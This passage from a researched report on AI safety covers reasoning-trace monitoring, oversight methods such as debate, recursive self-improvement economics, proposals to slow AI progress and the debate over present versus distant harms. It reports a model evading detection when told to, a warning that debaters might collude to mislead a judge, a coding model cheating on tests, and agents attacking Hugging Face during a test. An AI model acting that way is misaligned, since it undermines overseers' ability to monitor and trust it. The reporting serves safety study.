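The other development concerns the reasoning steps that many models write out before they answer or act. These steps have been among the best evidence of why a model did something, though they are imperfect, as Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests showed. According to Gizmodo, researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere described monitoring these steps as valuable but "fragile" in 2025.

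OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, states that monitors learn less from Astra's reasoning than from that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI stresses that most of this evidence comes from such tests, that it has seen no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text, and that Astra breaks safety rules less often than Sol overall.

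The first claim makes the last one harder to assess. On more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If a model misbehaves 100 times and monitors detect 80 cases, it gets 80 flags. A successor that misbehaves just as often but is detected half as often gets 40. Monitors can examine a model's actions as well as its written reasoning, so poorer detection probably does not explain the whole drop, and OpenAI has other tests that favour Astra. But the number of flags alone cannot distinguish better behaviour from poorer detection. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models that do not depend on their written reasoning.

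Outside experts worried more about what might follow. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped Transformer, a design that can repeat internal calculations without writing anything down. Several safety researchers feared that competitors would copy the design and extend it until people could not read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard. Without one, a company that accepted somewhat worse performance to keep its models' reasoning readable would be at a disadvantage.

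### Whether the stand-ins predict the real case

The judges in Khan and colleagues' study lacked only information, and any of them could have answered correctly after reading the story. But a person supervising a system with superhuman reasoning might read everything the system had read and still not understand why its answer was right. The debaters' training had also made them inclined to be honest, and it is unclear whether debate would work with models that were not. Engels and colleagues add that advanced debaters might cooperate to mislead the judge instead of exposing each other.

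The weak-to-strong experiments differ from the real case in two other ways. First, language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so a future model may imitate human mistakes much more easily than GPT-4 imitated a smaller model's. Larger students in the experiments copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes, but this is reassuring only if larger models also copy fewer human mistakes. Second, GPT-4 had probably seen people discuss many of the test tasks, but no such discussion exists for knowledge that no human has. Burns and colleagues partly addressed the second problem with image models. A strong model pretrained without labels still clearly outperformed the older, weaker model that taught it.

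Failures in these experiments are more informative than successes. If a method fails when the gap is modest and researchers can check the answers, there is little reason to trust it when the gap is large and they cannot. The low PGR for predicting human preferences should therefore count for more than the high PGR for language problems. This inference is uncertain, however, because larger students sometimes recovered more of the gap, so a method that fails today might work on a more capable model.

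Better stand-ins are possible. Burns and colleagues suggest having young schoolchildren supervise the strongest current models, which would combine human mistakes with a real difference in reasoning. Chess and formal mathematics could also be used, since programs can play chess better than any person and computers can check a finished proof. Amateurs could judge a debate between two chess programs about the best move, and a stronger program could then mark their verdicts. A method that passed such tests would deserve more confidence on questions with a checkable answer. But supervisors have no such check for whether a policy is fair or a research plan is wise, so they would still have to assume that skill at judging carries over to those questions.

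Companies do not yet appear to depend on these methods. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI developer using such oversight protocols in production. It also reports no known research on how people could keep up with the volume of code and experiments that automated AI research produces.

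## AI systems that do AI research

The agents that searched for alignment methods at Anthropic were a small example of AI systems doing AI research. If such systems can also make AI more capable, each generation could help build a better one, and progress could speed up without more researchers or computer chips. An *intelligence explosion* is the extreme form of this feedback. Russell and colleagues put self-improving systems on their long-term list in 2015, and by 2026 economists were trying to measure how strong the feedback had become.

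### An argument from 1965 and its sceptics

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

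"Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", I. J. Good's 1965 paper, opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would do so before 2000. It would be the last invention people ever needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Alignment researchers now work on meeting that condition. Good also argued that the machine would cause an "intelligence explosion" by designing better machines, but this will not happen if each improvement is much harder to find than the one before.

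In 2008 the main American association for AI, the AAAI, convened a panel of leading researchers to consider AI's long-term future. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control. At the time, AI scientists openly described their field's progress as somewhat disappointing. The panel suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and returning attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges", such as privacy and criminal uses of AI. However, some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion", and the panel agreed that research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable.

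Slides by Selman, the panel's co-chair, in *Intelligence Explosion* describe a shift in sentiment among a good fraction of AI researchers about five years after the panel, mainly because computer vision was beginning to work. The panel had judged the likelihood of an intelligence explosion from the pace of AI progress at the time, and had no model for identifying what evidence would change its judgement.

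### When each improvement speeds up the next

Economists have since supplied one. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that when A doubles, developers need half as much computing power to train a model of the same ability. By one measure, better algorithms reduced the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 in seven years. In the model,

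growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

where R is research effort, λ is how much extra effort speeds up progress, and β is how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If people do all the research, A grows more and more slowly unless companies keep hiring. If AI does the research, better software also means more research effort. In the simplest case R grows in proportion to A, and the formula becomes

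growth rate of A = A^(λ−β)

Progress then speeds up only if λ is greater than β. Suppose λ is 0.6 and the first doubling of A takes a year. If β is 0.5, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by about 1.07, so the second doubling takes about 11 months and the eleventh takes six. If β is 0.8, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by about 0.87, so the second takes nearly 14 months and the sixth takes two years. The machines do all the research in both cases, so full automation is not enough for an explosion, contrary to what Good assumed.

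In the accelerating case, the model's doubling times keep shrinking and add up to about 15 years, at which point A would be infinite, so the model can't be taken literally that far. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this mathematical result. They are more interested in *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI progress speeds up while the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stay the same. This would matter a great deal even if it ended after a few doublings.

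*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares AI progress to an epidemic. An infection spreads when each patient infects more than one other person, and AI progress amplifies itself when the feedback is stronger than the growing difficulty of research. In the simple model, this "reproduction number" would be λ/β, or 1.2 in the accelerating case and 0.75 in the other. Self-amplification can begin before progress visibly accelerates, just as an epidemic starts with few cases. Progress can also be fast without self-amplification, for example because companies are buying many more chips. A chart of rising capabilities therefore cannot show whether AI progress is amplifying itself.

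### Limits from chips, time and data

The simple model assumes that research effort (R) grows as fast as software (A) improves, but researchers also need computers for experiments. Suppose AI researchers and computing power contribute equally to research effort, and the supply of chips is fixed. R then grows only with the square root of A, and the exponent λ − β becomes λ/2 − β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the exponent falls from 0.1 to −0.2. Each doubling of A now multiplies the growth rate by 0.87 instead of 1.07, so the shortage of chips makes software growth slow down rather than speed up.

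Experiments use most of the computing power that companies devote to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for the final training of its models. Nobody knows how well clever researchers can make up for a lack of experiments. One study tried to estimate this from changes in prices and wages, but its findings were inconclusive.

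Experiments also take time. If a project needs eight months of thinking and programming and two months of training runs, AI that does the first part ten times faster shortens the project from ten months to 2.8. Even if AI did the first part instantly, the training runs would still take two months, so the project could be at most five times faster. Researchers could run more experiments side by side, but that requires more chips, and it doesn't help when the design of one experiment depends on the result of another.

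Some algorithms help only in very large models. There is evidence that past progress was faster at large scale than at small scale, so a laboratory with a fixed number of chips might be unable to use even brilliant ideas. Other improvements can raise efficiency only by a limited amount. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated the computing power that process needs, training would still need half as much as before, so efficiency could at most double. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts, in which progress jumps and then stalls until AI learns to help with the remaining part.

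Data could also be a limit, since better training data may account for much of what looks like better algorithms. Filtering internet text seems to give a one-time boost. AI could help more with reinforcement learning, because it could design the training tasks itself.

However, a company can loosen these limits as it grows, because more capable AI earns more revenue to spend on chips, data and further research. This loop is slower than the one inside the laboratory because it requires building data centres. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

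### Measuring the feedback in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues collected the available evidence on how much AI contributes to AI research. Most of it comes from the companies themselves.

| Measure | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' own estimates of their productivity with AI | About 4 times higher at Anthropic; 1.4 to 2 times higher in METR's survey of technical workers | People may misjudge their own speed |
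| Lines of code added per Anthropic engineer per day | About 8 times higher by the second quarter of 2026 than in 2024 | More code is not the same as more discoveries |
| Research decisions, Claude against human researchers | Claude did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for 2025 models | A good decision is only one part of a research project |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing used to run coding models internally | 100 times higher after six months | The starting share is unpublished, so it may still be small |

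All four measures are rising, but none of them measures progress in AI. In tests of complete research tasks, models generally beat people who have between 8 and 40 hours to improve a program's performance on a clear metric, but they usually fail at complex debugging. In Anthropic's alignment experiments, the agents also did best on problems that had a score.

To estimate the strength of the feedback, Cunningham and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one scale. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three quantities:

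(return to research) × (extra research effort per index point) × (index points gained from better software) > 1

One estimate of the return to research is about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling each year. Past models suggest that multiplying software efficiency by e (about 2.72) adds about 6.5 points to a model's score. One extra point would therefore have to raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

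The observed gain per point was lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not established that AI helped engineers. If Anthropic's engineers have become four times as productive since then, each point raised their productivity by about 9% (1.09^16 ≈ 4). At 15% per point, they would have become more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration by itself, although it appeared to be getting stronger.

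The conclusion depends heavily on uncertain estimates. In one estimate they cite, software efficiency rises tenfold each year instead of threefold. With that figure and the same growth in research inputs, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to around 7%, below the observed 9%. But they consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate, and a twofold gain, the top of METR's survey range, would make each point worth only about 4%. Their 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the most recent points may have been worth more. Companies already hold data that could narrow this range, especially data on how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI models.

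In November, two months after this calculation, METR reported that the rate of progress at Anthropic had doubled. This is the strongest sign so far that the feedback matters, but the rate could double once and then level off. Self-sustaining acceleration would require it to keep rising without additional staff or chips, and a single, heavily redacted measurement is not enough to establish that.

Naam's comparison of forecasts with real work at OpenAI suggests one way the doubters and METR could both be right. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capabilities, such as making a training program faster, from the *broad* ones the wider economy uses. The feedback loop needs only the narrow ones, so AI could start improving much faster at checkable tasks while remaining mediocre at running an office. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term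 than a broad one. Narrow progress could become broad, for instance if it led to a model that learned new jobs from very few examples.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that faster AI research would quickly transform the world. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but over decades and under human control. They treat the invention of new AI methods, the development of useful products and the adoption of those products as separate stages. Adoption is slow because firms have to reorganise their work and train staff, and hospitals and airlines need good evidence before they trust a new system. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to redesign the buildings and production lines.

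A survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, supports the claim about adoption. Nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. Better software security, for example, protects against both human hackers and AI agents. They are wary of restricting advanced AI to a few trusted companies, because that concentrates power and leaves everyone dependent on those companies' safeguards. Resilience also does not depend on knowing λ or β.

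Their argument is much stronger for the economy than for AI research itself. The feedback loop depends on a few AI companies using their own models, not on adoption by hospitals or airlines, and these companies have adopted them quickly, with few of the obstacles that slow other firms. Harm can also come before adoption, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a test. Resilience also takes time to build, so it is hardest to achieve when capabilities accelerate. It would still reduce the damage, and the case for it doesn't rule out slowing development as well.

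### Proposals to slow the pace

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that automated research could push AI capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. Its 1,171 signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing down together, because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. It does not call for an immediate slowdown.

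On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. The calculation that Cunningham and colleagues published three days later is compatible with this claim, because AI can speed up research a good deal before the acceleration sustains itself. Amodei also cited the Hugging Face attack as a reason to pace AI development. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

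Amodei proposed three steps:

- *Embedded evaluators*: outside experts, such as METR's staff, get ongoing access to a company much as employees do, check that it keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents.
- *Democratic coordination*: companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law stands in the way.
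- *Global coordination*: democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that the other side complies.

He had thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so he thinks an extra year or two would be well spent. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that day.

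### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

The proposal to embed evaluators in AI companies had made the most progress. Anthropic had begun working with them, OpenAI had committed to do the same, and a voluntary White House accord recommended similar steps. But Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that evaluators were not getting the full access the companies had promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. This lack of access affects every other proposal, since outsiders can't verify a slowdown if they can't see what a company is training.

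No law yet supported coordination among companies. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and rules on the overall pace of development. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes how the last two would work. After training a much more capable model, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, except for safety work. A government agency could extend the wait. Regulators could also block a model that crossed a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety. Amodei did not propose values for those thresholds.

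Anthropic adopted a much shorter wait of 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the delay could grow over time. The company also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work. Diario TI reports that Amodei presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

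If each new model helps to build its successor, a waiting period before a new model can be used limits the number of generations per year. A 14-day wait allows at most 26, and a 90-day wait allows four. At the speed of development in 2026, the 14-day wait would change very little, especially as a company can keep using its previous model in the meantime. It would start to matter only if generations followed one another within weeks.

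Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait in Anthropic's experiment hopelessly inadequate. He optimistically assumes that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 12 weeks, far less than the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped for in September. The law Amodei proposes could meet that standard, since six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months.

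Others want a ban. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports on a bill by Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders that would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI. Amodei rejects even a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build such AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei gives no reason in the essay to believe companies can build it safely, and would like him to say whether he would support a pause that included every country.

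Slowing American AI development may help China less than feared. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. When American companies hold back a new model, their Chinese rivals have less to copy, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead, though probably not eliminate it. These are one analyst's estimates of a situation that has never occurred, and they depend on China remaining short of chips. By the time of this analysis, the United States and China had agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but not on any limit to the pace of development.

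## The dispute over whether distant risks draw attention from present harms

The heads of the leading AI companies endorsed a slower pace in September 2026, more than three years after the first widely publicised call for a pause. Some of the AI industry's best-known critics opposed that call, made in March 2023, because they thought talk of future catastrophe distracted people from harms that AI was already causing. This objection, often called the distraction argument, combines several claims that need different kinds of evidence.

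### The letters of 2023

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. About 2,000 people had signed by the end of the month, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, and the count later reached 31,810. The institute said in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not want to halt all AI research or withdraw products already on the market.

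The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the harms of large language models. Its four listed authors, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, criticised the letter in a reply published on 31 March by DAIR (2023), the research institute that Gebru founded. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as marking synthetic media, but objected that it addressed none of the ongoing harms, which they said included the exploitation of workers, "massive data theft", synthetic media that reproduce prejudice, and the concentration of power. They wanted laws that make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products generate. Mitchell complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter's priorities benefited supporters of the Future of Life Institute,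 which had published it. The Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute.

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement in which hundreds of researchers and executives declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the preamble mentioned "a broad spectrum of important and urgent risks from AI", but the only AI risk named in the statement was extinction.

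In June 2023 an editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), the editors feared that such talk would fuel a race between nations to develop AI, weaken calls for regulation, and let a narrow group of technologists dominate the debate.

Price and Connelly (2023), a philosopher and a historian, replied in July in *Nature and the Machines*. They argued that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. They did not think the editors could have had the expertise to dismiss the risk with the certainty this requires. In October, *Nature* printed a letter from them titled *AI governance must deal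 with long-term risks as well*.

One objection is that this principle would forbid almost anything, because somebody can always imagine a large enough disaster. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. In one survey of machine-learning researchers, the median respondent put the chance of an outcome such as human extinction at 5%. Price makes a good case for taking catastrophic risk seriously, but even a serious risk can draw attention from present harms, and his argument does not settle whether this one does.

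### Four claims in one objection

Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works at the Future of Life Institute, lay out the distraction argument in formal steps. The first premise is that talk about existential risk has four effects: more hype and investment, executives dominating policy debates while calling for self-regulation, companies steering discussion towards the future, and politicians writing laws for future AI. The second premise is that these effects distract from present harms. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, although they accept that some distraction is possible.

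The claimed effects are better tested one at a time, because bundling them makes the argument easier to refute than it should be. If talk of extinction led lawmakers to neglect biased hiring software, that would be a distraction even if such talk had no effect on investment.

| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Attention is limited | People worry less, or journalists write less, about present harms than they would without talk of catastrophe |
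| Money and talent are limited | Funders or researchers leave present harms for distant ones |
| Companies gain from talk of distant danger | Warnings bring in investment or weaken regulation |
| Laws aim at the wrong target | Lawmakers drop or delay rules on present harms because of catastrophic risk |

All four claims depend on what would have happened otherwise, which is easy to get wrong. Suppose a newspaper's annual coverage of AI grows from 10 articles to 30, and articles on present harms grow from 8 to 12. Their number has risen by half, but their share of the coverage has fallen from 80% to 40%. Neither figure shows how many articles on present harms the newspaper would have printed if nobody had mentioned extinction.

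For years, people argued without measuring anything about whether distant risks draw attention from present harms. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argued that they do, because people and institutions have finite attention. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) wrote in *AI Risk Skepticism* that this scarcity is only apparent.

### What the survey experiments found

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether discussing AI's existential risks draws attention from its present harms in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, balanced the samples by gender and ideology, and let nobody take part twice.

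In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with their opening text, about AI as an existential threat. A second group read about immediate harms, a third about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone consistent across groups. Depending on the study, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

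As expected, the headlines about catastrophe raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change after reading about catastrophe | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
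| Capability | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The adjusted P values account for the 69 hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi registered in advance. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the only significant change is an increase. The fall of 0.42 points in the second study, the exception to the general pattern, narrowly missed the threshold, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. The third study's unadjusted P value was 0.45, which implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4. That interval rules out a fall as large as 0.42 but not a small one.

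In the third study, people in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) reached a compatible conclusion in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which includes a test of messages on 1,063 people. They report that the public becomes more concerned about AI when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health, and that warnings of extinction have not mobilised people for long. Some of the team work for campaign groups, so they have a practical interest in which messages succeed.

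The experiments are limited as evidence in this dispute because a participant can rate both bias and extinction 9 out of 10, while an editor with one front page or a parliament with one free afternoon has to choose between them. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank risks, which is closer to such a choice, but their article concentrates on the separate ratings. Reading five headlines once is also very different from following the news for years.

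Supporters of work on existential risk have sometimes overstated the result. The post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats the distraction claim as simply untrue. Hoes said more carefully in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The participants were members of the public, so their answers are not direct evidence of how editors, funders or legislators behave.

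### Journalism, money and talent

Krakovna (2018) considered these resources five years before the letters, in *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?* She argued that the two kinds of work hardly compete for funding. Much of the money for research on advanced AI came from donors such as the Open Philanthropy Project and Elon Musk, who were especially interested in that subject and unlikely to pay for safety work that applied only to current systems. She compared the two budgets to "two growing pies" with little overlap. She thought competition for researchers was negligible too, because the field was very small and attracted people with different motives. For example, someone who cares most about social justice is more likely to study algorithmic bias than superintelligence.

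She partly agreed with the critics about journalism. She wrote that most articles about advanced AI were alarmist, and that she would have been happy for the media to drop superintelligence and cover the safety and ethics of current systems instead.

Grants made in 2023 fit her view of funding. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023, three months after the statement on extinction, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Ford's support for DAIR rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. These examples show that funding continued after the statement, but funders may have begun planning the grants before it and might have given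 more without it.

Krakovna's reasoning also applies less well where one budget covers both kinds of work. Donors with fixed interests do not compete with one another, but a company that can pay for 50 safety researchers has to decide how many will study bias and how many will study biological weapons. A government institute, or a university department with one vacancy, has to make a similar choice. Competition is most likely in such places, but the 2023 grants provide no evidence about them.

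There is little direct evidence on journalism. Swoboda and colleagues cite data showing that Google searches for AI ethics and related harms grew or held steady as interest in existential risk rose. But searches don't measure what editors print. Interest in all AI topics was also growing after the release of ChatGPT, so present harms could have gained readers while losing their share of total attention, as in the newspaper example. A better test would count articles on each kind of harm in the weeks before and after a prominent warning.

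### Whether companies gain

Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued in Scientific American in 2023 that AI companies use pseudoscientific reports to direct regulators' attention to imaginary scenarios. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) asked in its headline whether the statement on extinction was a marketing ploy.

Investment in generative AI did rise nearly eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues think the simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the alarm. They add that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products, and that many signatories of the statement had nothing to sell.

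One of their counterexamples is weaker. In 2024, whistleblowers complained to the US securities regulator that OpenAI's staff agreements prevented employees from reporting safety risks to the authorities. Swoboda and colleagues infer that the company wanted less discussion of all harms. But, as the critics suspect, a company could gain most by talking freely about distant dangers while keeping quiet about specific faults in its products.

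OpenAI's pauses in training and Anthropic's restrictions on biology questions are hard to explain as advertising. A company might still benefit from rules that burden its smaller rivals more. Good evidence would include records of what companies lobby for in private, or a comparison of investment before and after particular warnings.

Even proof that people warn about distant risks for profit would not show that the warnings are false. Locksmiths profit from fear of burglary, but burglary is still a real risk. A profit motive is a reason to seek evidence from people who don't profit. DAIR wanted the same thing when it asked for decisions to include the people most affected by AI.

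### Which harms the laws cover

US policy since 2023 suggests that policymakers have not turned away from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues point out that President Biden's executive order of that year covered bias, fraud and the loss of jobs. In 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models, partly because he thought it overlooked the dangers of smaller models. The veto doesn't prove that the bill took no attention from present harms, since legislators had already spent time on it, but they also passed the deepfake bills.

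Laws from 2025 and 2026 also cover both distant risks and present harms. California enacted its Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which deals with catastrophic risk, within weeks of a law requiring companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI.

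The critics' best example is the European Union's decision to postpone the AI Act's duties for recruitment software and other high-risk uses. They feared this kind of delay, but it counts as distraction only if concern about catastrophe caused it, and business pressure for lighter rules could equally explain it.

Some rules address both present harms and catastrophic risks. The disclosure of training data and model designs that DAIR asked for would also help people who investigate catastrophic risks. Other rules address only one, and Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased and toxic material from training data, which may do nothing to prevent an existential catastrophe. A legislature that has time for only one measure of this kind must choose which problem to address.

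### The opposite complaint

People who worry about catastrophe sometimes make the opposite complaint, that companies count work on present harms, or on ordinary product quality, as AI safety. Suppose a company reports that it has 100 safety staff. If 60 of them stop its chatbot from insulting customers, 30 fight fraud and 10 study loss of control, the total makes the company's work on catastrophe look larger than it is. The company would probably have paid for most of the first group anyway to avoid losing customers.

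This complaint matters if, as Price's principle holds, even a small chance of catastrophe deserves serious work, because an inflated label can hide the fact that hardly anyone is doing that work. Public opinion may add to the pressure, since Trippenbach and colleagues' results give campaigners a reason to talk about mental health instead of extinction. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute itself began working with Florida's state agencies on harms from AI companion apps, including training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting incidents. One could see this as proof that an organisation can work on both present harms and distant risks, or as a diversion of staff time from the risks it was founded to reduce.

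It is often hard to say whether a piece of work addresses present harms or distant risks. A coding model that cheats on its tests is a defective product, and the same kind of cheating led to the attack on Hugging Face. Krakovna named interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, as useful for both, and Karvonen and Marks later used it to reduce racial bias in hiring decisions. It is more informative to ask whether a company would have done the work for commercial reasons alone, and whether the method would still help with a much more capable system.

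### Which claims hold up

The evidence refutes the simplest version of the objection, that people who read about catastrophe stop caring much about present harms. It also contradicts the claims that lawmakers stopped addressing those harms after 2023 and that funders stopped supporting the groups working on them. Companies clearly have an interest in how people talk about AI's dangers, but nobody has shown that warnings of extinction brought them investment or weaker regulation.

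No one has tested whether newspapers, legislatures and safety teams would have done more about present harms without the warnings about distant risks. The opposite complaint, that present harms draw attention from distant risks, is also untested. Companies could provide some of the missing evidence by publishing each year how many of their safety staff work on each kind of harm.

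## The argument for one interdisciplinary field

Some researchers propose ending the dispute over priorities by combining research on AI's present harms and its distant risks into one field. Their three main claims are that problems at different time horizons often have the same causes, that decisions about today's AI limit what anyone can do about later AI, and that no single discipline can determine what a system should do, check whether it does it, and decide who is responsible for what it does. These claims are largely true, but they are a stronger argument for cooperating on particular problems than for merging the fields.

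### Common causes

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that a language model writes both hate speech and instructions for making a bomb because of what was in the text it learned from. They add that many catastrophic scenarios are larger versions of harms that researchers already study. AI that permanently undermined democracy, for example, would be an extreme case of AI that distorts elections.

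However, problems with the same cause may need different remedies. A developer can find and delete most documents about explosives from the training data, but cannot easily remove prejudice this way because it appears in so much ordinary writing.

Remedies can also conflict. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite evidence that methods for reducing toxic language have biased models against marginalised groups, and a proof that making a model both robust and private is harder than achieving either alone. Suppose a filter blocks 95% of abusive messages, but also blocks 1% of harmless messages in standard English and 6% of those in a minority dialect. Someone who measured only abuse and someone who measured only fairness might disagree about whether to keep it. Such conflicts are a better reason for joint work than common causes are, because they can arise even between problems that have nothing else in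 common.

### Decisions that outlast today's systems

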